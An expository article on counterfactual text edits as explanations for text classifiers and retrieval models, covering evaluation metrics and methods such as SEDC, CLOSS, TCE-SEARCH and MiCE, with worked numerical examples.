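# Counterfactual text edits as explanations of language and retrieval models: words, sentences and characters

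## What a counterfactual text edit is and how it is judged

A counterfactual text edit is a change to a text that makes a model give a different output for it. Researchers use such edits to explain the original output. For example, a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative ones, labels the sentence "I loved the movie" positive. If "loved" is changed to "hated", it labels the sentence negative. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) introduces the method with this pair of sentences and concludes that the verb causes the output.

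Three of the four words stayed the same, so the swap of "loved" for "hated" must account for the new label. This shows that the swap is enough to flip this classifier on this sentence. It doesn't show that the classifier depends on "loved" in particular ("I adored the movie" would presumably come out positive too), or what the verb does in a longer review. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish necessary reasons from sufficient ones. A necessary reason is a part of the input such that any change to it alters the decision, while a sufficient reason is a set of new values that alters the decision when substituted into the input. By their account, nearly all existing counterfactual methods give sufficient reasons for a single input, and an edited sentence is one example.

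The example is also unsurprising, because the classifier does what any person would do. If changing the lead actor's name had flipped the label, a developer would have found a fault.

The *explained model* is the model whose decision the edit should explain. The *editor* writes the changed text, and it can be a search program, a second language model, the explained model itself or a person. Editing by hand is slow. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 66 studies, cites a project in which writing and checking a single edit took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents.

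### Why this output and not another

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people, before the idea was applied to text. The systems making these decisions may have millions of interacting variables, and their owners may want to keep the internal workings secret. In the paper's example, a loan applicant is told that the bank refused because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. This doesn't reveal the model's internal logic, but the applicant can use it. Wachter and colleagues list three uses: understanding the decision, contesting it, and working out what to change for a better result next time. For text classifiers, understanding the decision probably matters most, since someone who writes a film review, for example, rarely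 wants it to get a different label. Developers also use counterfactuals for debugging.

A counterfactual edit may satisfy people as an explanation because explanations are contrastive. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found wide agreement on this point. People tend to ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what they expected or had in mind instead (the foil). They often leave Q unsaid. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot would also explain turning on the air conditioning.

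Contrastive questions are also easier to answer because only the differences between fact and foil matter, an argument Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) carried this over to text. A *contrastive edit* is meant to change the output to one specified alternative, so the explanation depends on which alternative is chosen. In the paper's example, the question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit explains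 why the model didn't give that alternative, so the same answer has two valid explanations.

When a classifier has only two labels, the foil is the label the model did not predict. With more labels, researchers have to choose one. Ross and colleagues used the label the model ranked second, while Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, drew one at random in their classification tasks. A second-ranked label is presumably easier to reach, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

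### The search for the smallest edit

Write $f$ for the explained model, $x$ for the original text, $y'$ for the wanted output and $d$ for some measure of the distance between two texts. The task is then

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The counterfactual is the text closest to $x$ among all texts that get the output $y'$. Without the condition on the output, the closest text would be $x$ itself. The distance is needed because any negative text, such as "The hotel was filthy", would otherwise count as an explanation of why "I loved the movie" is positive.

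The condition varies slightly between papers. When any other output will do, it becomes $f(x') \neq f(x)$, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) also require the classifier's probability for $y'$ to exceed a threshold, which users can set to rule out edits that only just change the prediction. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that the same optimisation problem defines adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a model gets wrong although the right answer is clear.

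Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second is the distance. The solver raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to $y'$. This works well for incomes and exam scores, because a program can change an income by one pound, check whether the output moves the right way, and continue. It can't turn "loved" into "hated" in small steps like these.

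The number of candidates is a problem too. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ four-word sequences. Even if the editor may replace only one of the four words, it has some 120,000 candidates to try. Practical editors therefore don't try every candidate, and they return the smallest edit they found. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that their editor's result is the smallest in the whole space of possible texts.

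When a record contains only a few numbers, one can find the smallest change that alters a model's prediction and measure how far an editor overshoots it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) did this for language models that had to edit a record so that their own prediction would change. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time on all three datasets, but its edits overshot the smallest successful change by an average of 16, 42 and 50 percent of each dataset's full span. Nobody can run this check exhaustively on film reviews.

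### What an editor can change

An editor can delete text, insert text ("I never loved the movie") or substitute one piece of text for another ("hated" for "loved"). A rewrite ("The movie bored me") combines so many of these operations that listing them individually is no longer useful. The *granularity* of an edit is the unit it works on, which can be a character, a word or a longer stretch (several words or a whole sentence).

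Models process text as *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as words, sentences or characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several subword tokens. "Loved" is normally a single token, but "lovved" might become "lov" and "ved", depending on the model. A one-letter edit can therefore replace a common token with two that seldom occur together in training text, which may be a large change to the model's input even though it looks small to a reader.

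A *language model* assigns probabilities to tokens, usually to each possible next token given the ones before it. A *masked language model* instead predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. For "I ___ the movie", it might suggest "loved", "watched", "saw" and "hated". These substitutes are plausible but don't necessarily change the label; "I watched the movie" may well still be classified as "positive". The editor must therefore try each substitute on the model being explained or steer the suggestions beforehand. Gilo and Markovitch steer them by training a separate masked model on the texts of each class. One of their edits replaces a single word in "this beautifully animated epic is never dull", changing "dull" to "entertaining" but keeping the praise earlier in the sentence.

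The explained model need not be a classifier. A *retrieval model*, the core of a search engine, takes a *query* and a collection of *documents*, gives every document a *score* for that query and returns the documents as a ranked list. Many retrieval models compute the score from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

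$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see what an edit does. Let the query be (3, 4), document A (4, 3) and document B (0, 5). A scores 24/25 = 0.96 and B scores 20/25 = 0.80, so A ranks first. Now suppose an edit to A moves its embedding to (5, 0). Its score falls to 15/25 = 0.60 and B overtakes it. The first $k$ places of the list are the *top-k*, and "in the top-k" or "outside it" can play the part that "positive" and "negative" play for a classifier.

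### Validity, minimality and fluency

Most work judges edits by three criteria, under varying names. *Validity* asks whether the edit changes the explained model's output. Over $N$ inputs, researchers report it as the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of edits that change the output}}{N}$$

An edit of input $x_i$ counts when $f(x'_i)$ differs from $f(x_i)$, so 90 successes in 100 give 0.90. A stricter version counts only edits that reach the intended output, $f(x'_i) = y'_i$. With two labels the versions agree. With more they can differ, and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues give a case where they do. A language model correctly answered 16 to a sum about boxes of sweets, then had to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25. It changed one number and, on reading the revised problem, answered 26. The output changed, so the loose count accepts the edit; the strict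 count rejects it. (The correct answer to the revised problem was 22.)

Wang and colleagues note in their survey that some studies let human annotators, or a separate strong classifier, decide whether the edited text has the target label. This tests whether the *true label*, the answer a competent person would give, has changed. The test is reasonable for training data but wrong for an explanation, because a faulty model may change its prediction when the true label has not changed, and the explanation should expose that fault.

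*Minimality* asks how little of the text the edit changes. The most common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in words or in characters. Long texts offer more to change, so researchers divide by length:

$$d_{\text{norm}}(x, x') = \frac{\text{Lev}(x, x')}{|x|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{Lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

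Ross and colleagues count words and use the first form, which divides by the length of the original. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, as do Kalyvas and colleagues. An edit that adds four words to a four-word sentence therefore scores 1.0 on the first form and 0.5 on the second. McAleese and Keane subtract the distance from 1 and report a similarity, so a higher score is better in their work.

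Minimality means little for edits that fail, since an editor that returned every text unchanged would score perfectly on it. This is a good reason to report distances only for valid edits, as Dehghanighobadi and colleagues do.

Counting edits ignores meaning, so other studies compare embeddings. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, measure minimality as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. Kalyvas and colleagues report both edit distance and embedding similarity because, they argue, no single distance captures how alike two texts are. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) uses eight measures of how far paraphrases of programming tasks stray from the original wording. Asking for preserved meaning is somewhat contradictory, since an edit that turns praise into complaint changes the meaning.

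*Fluency* asks whether the edited text reads naturally. The standard estimate is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each of the $n$ tokens $t_i$ after the ones before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. If each of four tokens has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of them drops to 1/10,000 and the others don't change, it rises to about 56. Because a single unlikely token can raise perplexity this much, McAleese and Keane report the median over all edits rather than the mean.

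Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. McAleese and Keane use GPT-2, an older English model, whereas *Macro* (2026), which studies edits in several languages, uses the multilingual mGPT, so their figures are not directly comparable. Lower perplexity also does not always mean better text. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), biographies that a program reconstructed without any intended edit had lower perplexity than the originals, apparently because reconstruction simplified them.

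Ross and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each edit with the original text. They hide each token in turn, average a masked language model's error in predicting the hidden tokens, and divide the edited text's average by the original's. The ideal ratio is 1.0, which means the edited text is just as natural as the original.

None of the three criteria involves a reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) argues that flip rate and textual similarity only approximate the quality of a counterfactual, because they do not measure whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

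### How the distance measure picks the edit

"I loved the movie" has 4 words and 17 characters, including spaces. Here are three edits of it, with each distance divided by the length of the original.

| Edited sentence | Word edits | Word distance | Character edits | Character distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hated the movie | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.18 |
| I lovved the movie | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |
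| I never loved the movie | 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.35 |

Changing "loved" to "hated" takes three substitutions, because the words share their last two letters. The misspelling takes one inserted letter. Adding "never" takes six inserted characters, including the space.

Suppose that all three edits flip the classifier. If $d$ counts changed words, they are equally close to the original, so any of them could be the answer. If $d$ counts changed characters, the misspelling is clearly the closest, and the explanation of the positive label becomes a doubled v, even though the true label of the misspelled sentence is still positive. A person shown "hated" learns that the classifier responds to the verb's meaning, and a person shown "lovved" learns that it responds to spelling. Both may be true of the same classifier, and the choice of $d$ determines which one the person sees.

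Counting word edits also has flaws. A typo in one word counts as much as a one-word change that reverses the meaning. *VDE Bench* (2026), a test of programs that edit text inside images of documents, uses a character-level measure because it catches typing errors that word-based measures can miss. Word counts also give high scores to rewrites that keep much of the meaning. "The movie bored me" is close in meaning to "I hated the movie", yet it takes four word edits on a four-word sentence and scores 1.0, the same as a sentence about an unrelated subject.

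The choice of distance also matters outside text. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that it has a significant impact on results. Wachter and colleagues show this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, had a prediction slightly above the mean. Under plain squared distance, the counterfactual that lowered the prediction to the mean had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After the researchers rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, the values were 3.0 and 34.0. The same prediction was therefore explained mainly by grades under one distance and mainly by the exam score under the other. For another student, the plain distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

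## Deleting and replacing single words

A 57-word film review has 1.7 million possible one-word edits if the vocabulary holds 30,000 words, too many to try one by one. Word-level editors therefore choose positions worth changing, propose a few replacements for each, and test combinations on the model being explained. Wang and colleagues call this family of methods "identify and then generate" in their survey.

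### Deletion

The simplest edit is to delete a word without replacing it, which makes the second step unnecessary. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation of a document's label as a set of words $E$ such that removing all of them from the document $D$ changes the label, $C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D)$, but removing only some of them does not.

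Their algorithm, SEDC, removes each word in turn and records the classifier's new score. Any word whose removal flips the label is an explanation by itself. SEDC then takes the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other label and tests it in a pair with each remaining word. It keeps extending the set whose removal has moved the score furthest, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. For example, if removing "hate" and "furious" flips the label, SEDC does not test "hate", "furious" and "never".

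For linear classifiers, SEDC's first explanation is provably a smallest one. The score is a sum, $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the (possibly weighted) count of word $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight. Removing a word subtracts $\beta_j x_j$, whatever else the document contains. Removing the $k$ words with the largest terms therefore lowers the score at least as much as removing any other $k$ words, and SEDC removes words in that order. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of one word depends on the others, so the proof doesn't apply and a smaller explanation may exist.

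Martens and Provost tried SEDC on classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with adult content. With at most 30 words per explanation, it explained 84 percent of the test pages for a linear classifier, and the smallest explanations averaged 15 words. One explanation consisted of "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Some explanations also exposed labelling errors. People had labelled these pages harmless, but the words in the explanations showed that the classifier was right to disagree.

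Another approach is to rank all the words by importance, then delete the most important first. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, produce such rankings. They remove random words from many copies of a text, fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and use each word's coefficient as its importance. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) turned them into counterfactual methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, by deleting words in ranked order until the label changed.

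On their three text datasets, the choice of method hardly mattered. All three methods explained at least 98.9 percent of the texts, usually by deleting one or two words. For the linear classifier on newsgroup posts, each method needed to delete a median of 2 words, compared with 11 for random deletion. SEDC was the fastest, with a median of 0.19 seconds per post, compared with about 3 seconds for the other two.

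For a neural network that predicts gender from Facebook likes, SEDC explained only 70 percent of cases, while LIME-C explained 94 percent. In some non-linear models, removing any single feature leaves the score unchanged, so SEDC picks its first feature at random and may run out of steps before it finds an explanation. Redundant evidence in a text can cause the same problem. Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, give the example of a news item in which JPMorgan "is closing in on a deal" and sources are "optimistic for deal completion". Removing "closing" barely changes the prediction, because the rest of the item supports it too.

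The classifiers in these two deletion studies treat a document as a bag of words, ignoring word order, so deleting a word sets one count to zero. Newer classifiers take word order into account. Many build on BERT or RoBERTa, masked language models that researchers train further for a particular task. Deleting "loved" gives such a classifier the input "I the movie", which is unlike most of its training text. If the label changes, the cause may be the missing verb or the broken sentence. Deletion also doesn't show the reader what a negative review would look like, so Gilo and Markovitch distinguish sets of deleted words from the usual counterfactuals, which are complete texts with a different label.

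Some deletions do leave good sentences. Yang and colleagues flip one prediction by removing "no" from "there can be no certainty a deal will complete". Researchers are also still developing deletion methods, such as FRED (Garreau, 2023), which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal affects the prediction most.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Replacing a word keeps the sentence complete, but there are again 1.7 million candidates to consider. If the explained model is a neural network whose internals are accessible, its gradient can be used to quickly estimate the effect of every candidate.

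The network turns each token $i$ into an embedding $e_i$ and computes from all the embeddings a score $s$ for the wanted label. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} s$ contains one number per dimension of $e_i$: the rate at which $s$ rises as that dimension increases. For a small step $\delta$,

$$s(e_i + \delta) \approx s(e_i) + \delta \cdot \nabla_{e_i} s$$

Swapping token $i$ for a word $w$ is the step $\delta = e_w - e_i$, so the estimated change in the score is

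$$\Delta s \approx (e_w - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} s$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradients at every position. After that, each candidate costs a single dot product.

A linear estimate of a swap's effect can be badly wrong because a swap is not a small step. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where "loved" puts $z$ at −4 and "hated" puts it at +4. At −4, the probability is 0.018 and the slope is also about 0.018. The estimated probability after the swap is therefore 0.018 + 8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.16, too low to flip the prediction, but the true value is 0.98. The estimate is too low because the probability curve is almost flat around "loved", where the classifier is highly confident in "positive". The estimate would still rank candidate words correctly in this example, since a higher $z$ always means a higher probability. In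 a real network, with hundreds of dimensions and interacting words, the ranking can be wrong too.

HotFlip, an attack method first designed for changing single characters, ranks swaps by this estimate. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, adapted it to whole tokens. With its original settings, it failed to change a film-review classifier's prediction on 37 percent of reviews. The failure rate fell to 7 percent when they let it keep 100 partial edits at a time instead of 10 and made new edits change different positions, so the search method evidently matters a great deal. HotFlip still can't detect swaps that work only together, because it scores a set of swaps by adding their individual estimates, and the gradient doesn't favour grammatical text.

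### CLOSS: swaps that work together

Pope and Fern's own method, CLOSS, addresses both weaknesses. To find replacements, it first lets gradient descent move the embeddings freely:

$$\min_{E'} \; \text{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the model $M$ gives more probability to the wanted label $y'$. The second penalises changes to the embeddings so that most stay the same. The moved embeddings usually match no actual word, so CLOSS feeds them through the classifier and then through the output layer of the masked language model on which the classifier was built. This layer produces a plausible token for each position. Training the classifier has altered its inner layers, so Pope and Fern retrain the output layer to fit them. Each of 30 optimisation steps adds one new token per position, giving 30 candidates for each position.

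CLOSS uses the gradient to estimate where a change matters most and keeps only those positions, up to 15 percent of the text. A 60-token review then has 9 positions and 270 candidate swaps. To choose among them, CLOSS uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of a player's average contribution to a team. Here the players are the swaps, and a team's value $v$ is how far its swaps together move the model's score.

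Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier gives "Superb cast, superb script, fine camerawork" a 0.05 probability of being negative. Swap A changes the first "superb" to "awful" and raises the probability to 0.15. Swap B does the same to the second "superb" and raises it to 0.20. Both together raise it to 0.75. So $v(A) = 0.10$, $v(B) = 0.15$ and $v(AB) = 0.70$. The Shapley value averages what a swap adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

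$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.15) = 0.325$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.10) = 0.375$$

A third swap, C, changes "fine" to "dull" and contributes 0.20 whatever else has changed. An editor that tests swaps one at a time would rank C first. But C with A reaches only 0.35, and C with B only 0.40, so neither pair flips the label.

CLOSS simplifies the calculation by considering only sets with a fixed number of swaps. A swap's value is the average value of the sets that include it minus the average value of the sets that don't. For sets of two, the values are 0.70 for AB, 0.30 for AC and 0.35 for BC. A then gets 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, and B gets 0.525 − 0.30 = 0.225. C, which looked best alone, gets the lowest value, 0.325 − 0.70 = −0.375. With 270 candidates there are far too many sets to test, so CLOSS samples about 300 at random. Each test contributes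 to the estimate for every swap in the set.

The last step is a beam search, which builds several partial edits in parallel. Starting from the unchanged text, CLOSS extends each partial edit with the 15 best swaps by Shapley value and runs the classifier on every result. It keeps the 15 edits that best balance a high probability for the wanted label against few changed tokens, and extends those again. It stops at the first edit that flips the label. A user can cap the share of changed tokens, but the search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit.

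Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 film reviews of at most 100 words. One of their comparison methods, BERT-Attack, takes its replacements directly from BERT as it reads the original text. They removed its usual restrictions, which are there to preserve the true label. These are the results for a RoBERTa classifier:

| Editor | Failed to flip | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72 |
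| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 85 |
| CLOSS without moved embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63 |
| HotFlip with the wider search | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| BERT-Attack, unrestricted | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78 |

The Shapley values are clearly worth the computation they require, though it is considerable. CLOSS queried the classifier 558 times per review, against 305 for HotFlip. Moving the embeddings produces more flips but less natural text. Human judges who ranked edits by grammar put CLOSS (average rank 1.54) slightly ahead of BERT-Attack (1.68) and well ahead of HotFlip (2.50). On a second task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, HotFlip failed a little less often than CLOSS (3.4 against 5.1 percent). Most of CLOSS's failures seem to come from too few candidates, since the failure rate on reviews fell to 0.4 percent with 300 candidates per position instead of 30. McAleese and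 Keane later tested CLOSS alongside newer editors.

Individual edits are more informative about the classifiers than the averages are. In a review praising an episode of *Columbo*, changing "best" to "worst" flipped the label, although the praise for the "excellent" acting and "ingenious" plot remained. In the question task, the classifier labelled a passage as answering "When was Luther's last sermon?" but not "When was Luther's new sermon?". It also accepted an unsuitable passage after CLOSS changed "commentators" in the question to "agreements", a near match for a word in the passage. Pope and Fern conclude that the classifier relies heavily on words that the question and passage share.

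CLOSS can only substitute, but its substitutions sometimes effectively delete a word. For example, it changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series", which removes the praise by turning "loved" into a non-word. The perplexity averages don't show such cases.

### Lists of opposite words

In sentiment analysis, one could look up antonyms to find replacement words, but many tasks have no obvious antonyms. Yang and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts from news reports whether a possible company merger will go through. Experts in economics and finance predicted this correctly 64 percent of the time and the classifier 89 percent, so human intuition is a poor guide to which words matter.

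Their method, REP-SCD, learns its lists of opposites from the classifier. It removes a word from many articles and averages the change in the output. Words such as "announced" and "agreement" push the output towards a completed deal, while "talks" and "considering" push it towards a rumour. To edit an article, REP-SCD starts with the most important word, hides it and uses a masked language model to suggest substitutes. It keeps only those that appear on the opposite list, and moves on to the next word until the label flips. One edit changed "is considering a merger" to "is announcing a merger", and another changed a price from 3 billion euros to 3 million.

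The masked model keeps the edit grammatical, while the list steers it toward the other class. Users can inspect the lists and presumably correct them, which gives them more control than CLOSS does. The lists need inspecting because "could" is among the 15 strongest words on both. The method may also fail to flip the prediction, because the masked model's suggestions may not include any words from the list. Yang and colleagues therefore added two fallbacks, which delete a word or insert one ("has *not* confirmed"). With all three variants, they found at least one counterfactual for each of 500 test articles.

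Finance experts rated these edits 4.35 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 2.00 for HotFlip's, and 4.00 for whether the explanation made sense, compared with 3.15 for HotFlip's. The ratings pool all three variants, so they don't show how good the list-based replacements are by themselves. Dobiczek (2025) reports in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* that experts and laypeople both prefer minimal changes, but that the editors compared may not handle financial vocabulary well enough to give plausible explanations.

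### Search under a chosen distance

CLOSS and REP-SCD each have a built-in definition of a small edit, while Gilo and Markovitch's program, TCE-SEARCH, lets the user choose any measure of distance between texts. TCE-SEARCH needs only the classifier's probabilities, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

At each step, TCE-SEARCH can delete a word, or use a masked language model to replace or insert one. It can also take words from word banks, each of which lists the ten words of a given part of speech that are most clearly over-represented in the training texts of the target class. For sentiment tasks, it can also use antonyms from the WordNet dictionary. A language model filters out candidates that read much less naturally than the original.

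To decide which candidate to develop next, the program computes

$$f = (1 - w)\,g + w\,h$$

and picks the lowest value. Here $g$ is the distance from the original text, and $h$ measures how far the classifier's probability for the wanted label still falls short of the required threshold, as a share of that threshold. The search begins with $w = 1$, so that only the flip matters, and halves $w$ in each new round.

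Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.5. Candidate P changes 10 percent of the words and reaches a probability of 0.30, so $g = 0.1$ and $h = 0.4$. Candidate Q changes 30 percent and reaches 0.45, so $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$. At $w = 1$ the program ranks Q first, because Q scores 0.1 and P scores 0.4, and lower is better. At $w = 0.25$ it ranks P first, because P scores 0.175 and Q scores 0.25. The early rounds thus find an edit quickly, and later rounds search for a smaller one for as long as the user is willing to wait.

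TCE-SEARCH always returns a valid counterfactual, because it starts from the closest training text that already has the wanted label and replaces it only with a closer one. The result may not be the closest possible counterfactual, because A*-type searches are guaranteed to find an optimal result only if $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance, and the $h$ used here may overestimate it.

Removing the word banks made the edits significantly larger on all eight datasets tested. On short film-review sentences, the average share of changed words rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Removing the dictionary antonyms made no significant difference. Words that distinguish the classes in the data apparently work better as opposites than dictionary antonyms do. They are also available when the classes are topics, where a word such as "football" has no antonym.

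TCE-SEARCH had mixed results against Ross and colleagues' editor, which rewrites whole spans. Its edits stayed closer in meaning to the original texts, by embedding distance, on all four sentiment datasets. But on Yelp restaurant reviews, its average word distance was 0.56, against 0.27 for the span editor. Long reviews have many possible edits, so a limited search probably falls back on an unrelated training text fairly often, which would raise the average. TCE-SEARCH was also allowed more model calls, about 2,000 against 1,080.

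### Choosing all the replacements at once

The editors described so far add one change at a time. An editor can instead treat substitution as an assignment problem. The words of the text form one side of a graph, and the possible replacements form the other. Each connection between a word and a replacement has a weight, such as their distance in meaning, and the task is to pair every word with its own replacement so that the total weight is as low as possible.

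Choosing the pair with the lowest weight first can miss the assignment with the lowest total. Suppose that replacing "good" has a weight of 1 with "bad" and 2 with "poor", while replacing "fine" has a weight of 2 with "bad" and 5 with "poor". Replacing "good" with "bad" first forces "fine" to become "poor", for a total of 6. The best assignment replaces "good" with "poor" and "fine" with "bad", for a total of 4. Exact algorithms slow down as the graph grows, so for large graphs one can train a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, to approximate the solution. One can also use this kind of matching to edit search queries.

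An exact solver finds the pairing with the lowest sum of word-pair weights, while a trained network only approximates it. These weights don't account for the classifier's output, so even the optimal pairing may not flip the label, and if it does, a smaller edit might also have flipped it. A user controls the result through the weights and the list of allowed replacements.

### Where word substitution breaks down

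Negation is a problem for any method that gives each word its own direction. In "the deal is not closing currently", "closing" counts against the deal. REP-SCD handles this by scoring "not closing" as a unit and reversing the sign for "closing", but it checks only the word immediately before, so it would miss the negation in "not likely to be closing". An editor restricted to substitution also can't insert "not", which is often the most natural way to reverse a sentence's meaning.

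Changing a model's prediction sometimes requires edits in several places. CLOSS could usually make the question classifier reject a passage by changing one word it shared with the question, but making the classifier accept a passage was much harder. In one case, CLOSS changed "Who was the number two draft pick for 2011?" to "Who was the show two draft pick for Kate?" and altered two words of the passage. These edits changed the classifier's answer, but a reader learns little from them. Even a successful one-word edit can leave a text that contradicts itself, as when a *Columbo* episode is called the "worst" but its cast is still described as excellent.

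Reasoning across sentences is harder still. For long texts, TCE-SEARCH selects one sentence at a time and searches for changes within it. This suits a review whose verdict is in one sentence, but not a text whose sentences depend on each other. Wang and colleagues include such a text in their survey, a short story about Kelly, who has been playing a video game for weeks, finally beats the last level and is happy. If we change the second sentence so that Kelly never beat the game, we also have to remove the victory and Kelly's happiness about it. Each of these changes makes sense only with the others, and the new ending, in which Kelly is sad to be stuck, differs from the old one by more than a single word.

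## Rewriting spans and sentences with a trained editor

To edit Kelly's story properly, an editor has to change several sentences consistently, and the new text may need more words than the old. A language model can do this if the editor cuts gaps into the text and lets the model fill each one with any number of words. Ross and colleagues built MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) on this idea. MiCE first trains a language model to fill gaps with text that suits a given label. It then searches for the smallest share of the text it has to replace to flip the prediction of the model being explained.

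### Filling gaps to suit a label

MiCE uses T5, a language model pretrained to restore missing stretches of text. T5 fills a gap with words that fit the surrounding text, which is a drawback here because the words around a gap in a positive review mostly suggest that something positive is missing.

Ross and colleagues therefore train T5 further on the explained model's training texts. They hide part of each text, put its label in front and have T5 restore the hidden part. Given "positive: I ___ the movie", for example, T5 should produce "loved". T5 thus learns which words tend to go with each label. To edit a positive review, MiCE hides some of its words and puts "negative" in front.

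MiCE hides the tokens to which the explained model is most sensitive. It uses the same gradient as HotFlip, but only its size:

$$a_i = \|\nabla_{e_i} s\|_1 = \sum_d \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{i,d}}\right|$$

Here $s$ is again the score for the label, and $d$ runs over the dimensions of the embedding $e_i$. A large $a_i$ means a small change to the token's embedding would move the score a lot. During training, MiCE hides the 20 to 55 percent of tokens with the largest $a_i$, picking the exact share at random, and merges neighbouring hidden tokens into one gap.

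The label in front can be the correct one from the dataset or the prediction of the model being explained. Both choices produce similar edits, so people can use the method without the correct labels, but they need access to the model's gradients.

### Searching for the smallest rewrite

MiCE hides the most important tokens in a text and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. It finds the share to hide by binary search between 0 and 55 percent, so it starts with 27.5 percent, or about 63 tokens in a film review of 230. If one of the 15 versions flips the prediction, MiCE next tries 13.75 percent; if none does, it tries 41.25 percent. Suppose 27.5 percent works, 13.75 fails and 20.6 works. The fourth and last attempt then hides 17.2 percent, or about 40 tokens. This search assumes that hiding more text makes a flip more likely, which is plausible but not guaranteed when T5 fills the gaps at random.

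If no version flips the prediction, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability of the target label and edits them again, for up to three rounds. This is a beam search like the one in CLOSS, except that one step can rewrite dozens of words.

The search is slow, taking about 15 seconds on average to edit a film review. Each round after the first can require 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 texts from T5 and as many runs of the explained model. Ross and colleagues call the amount of computation the method's main shortcoming. T5 must also be retrained for each task, which isn't necessary for editors that prompt a large language model.

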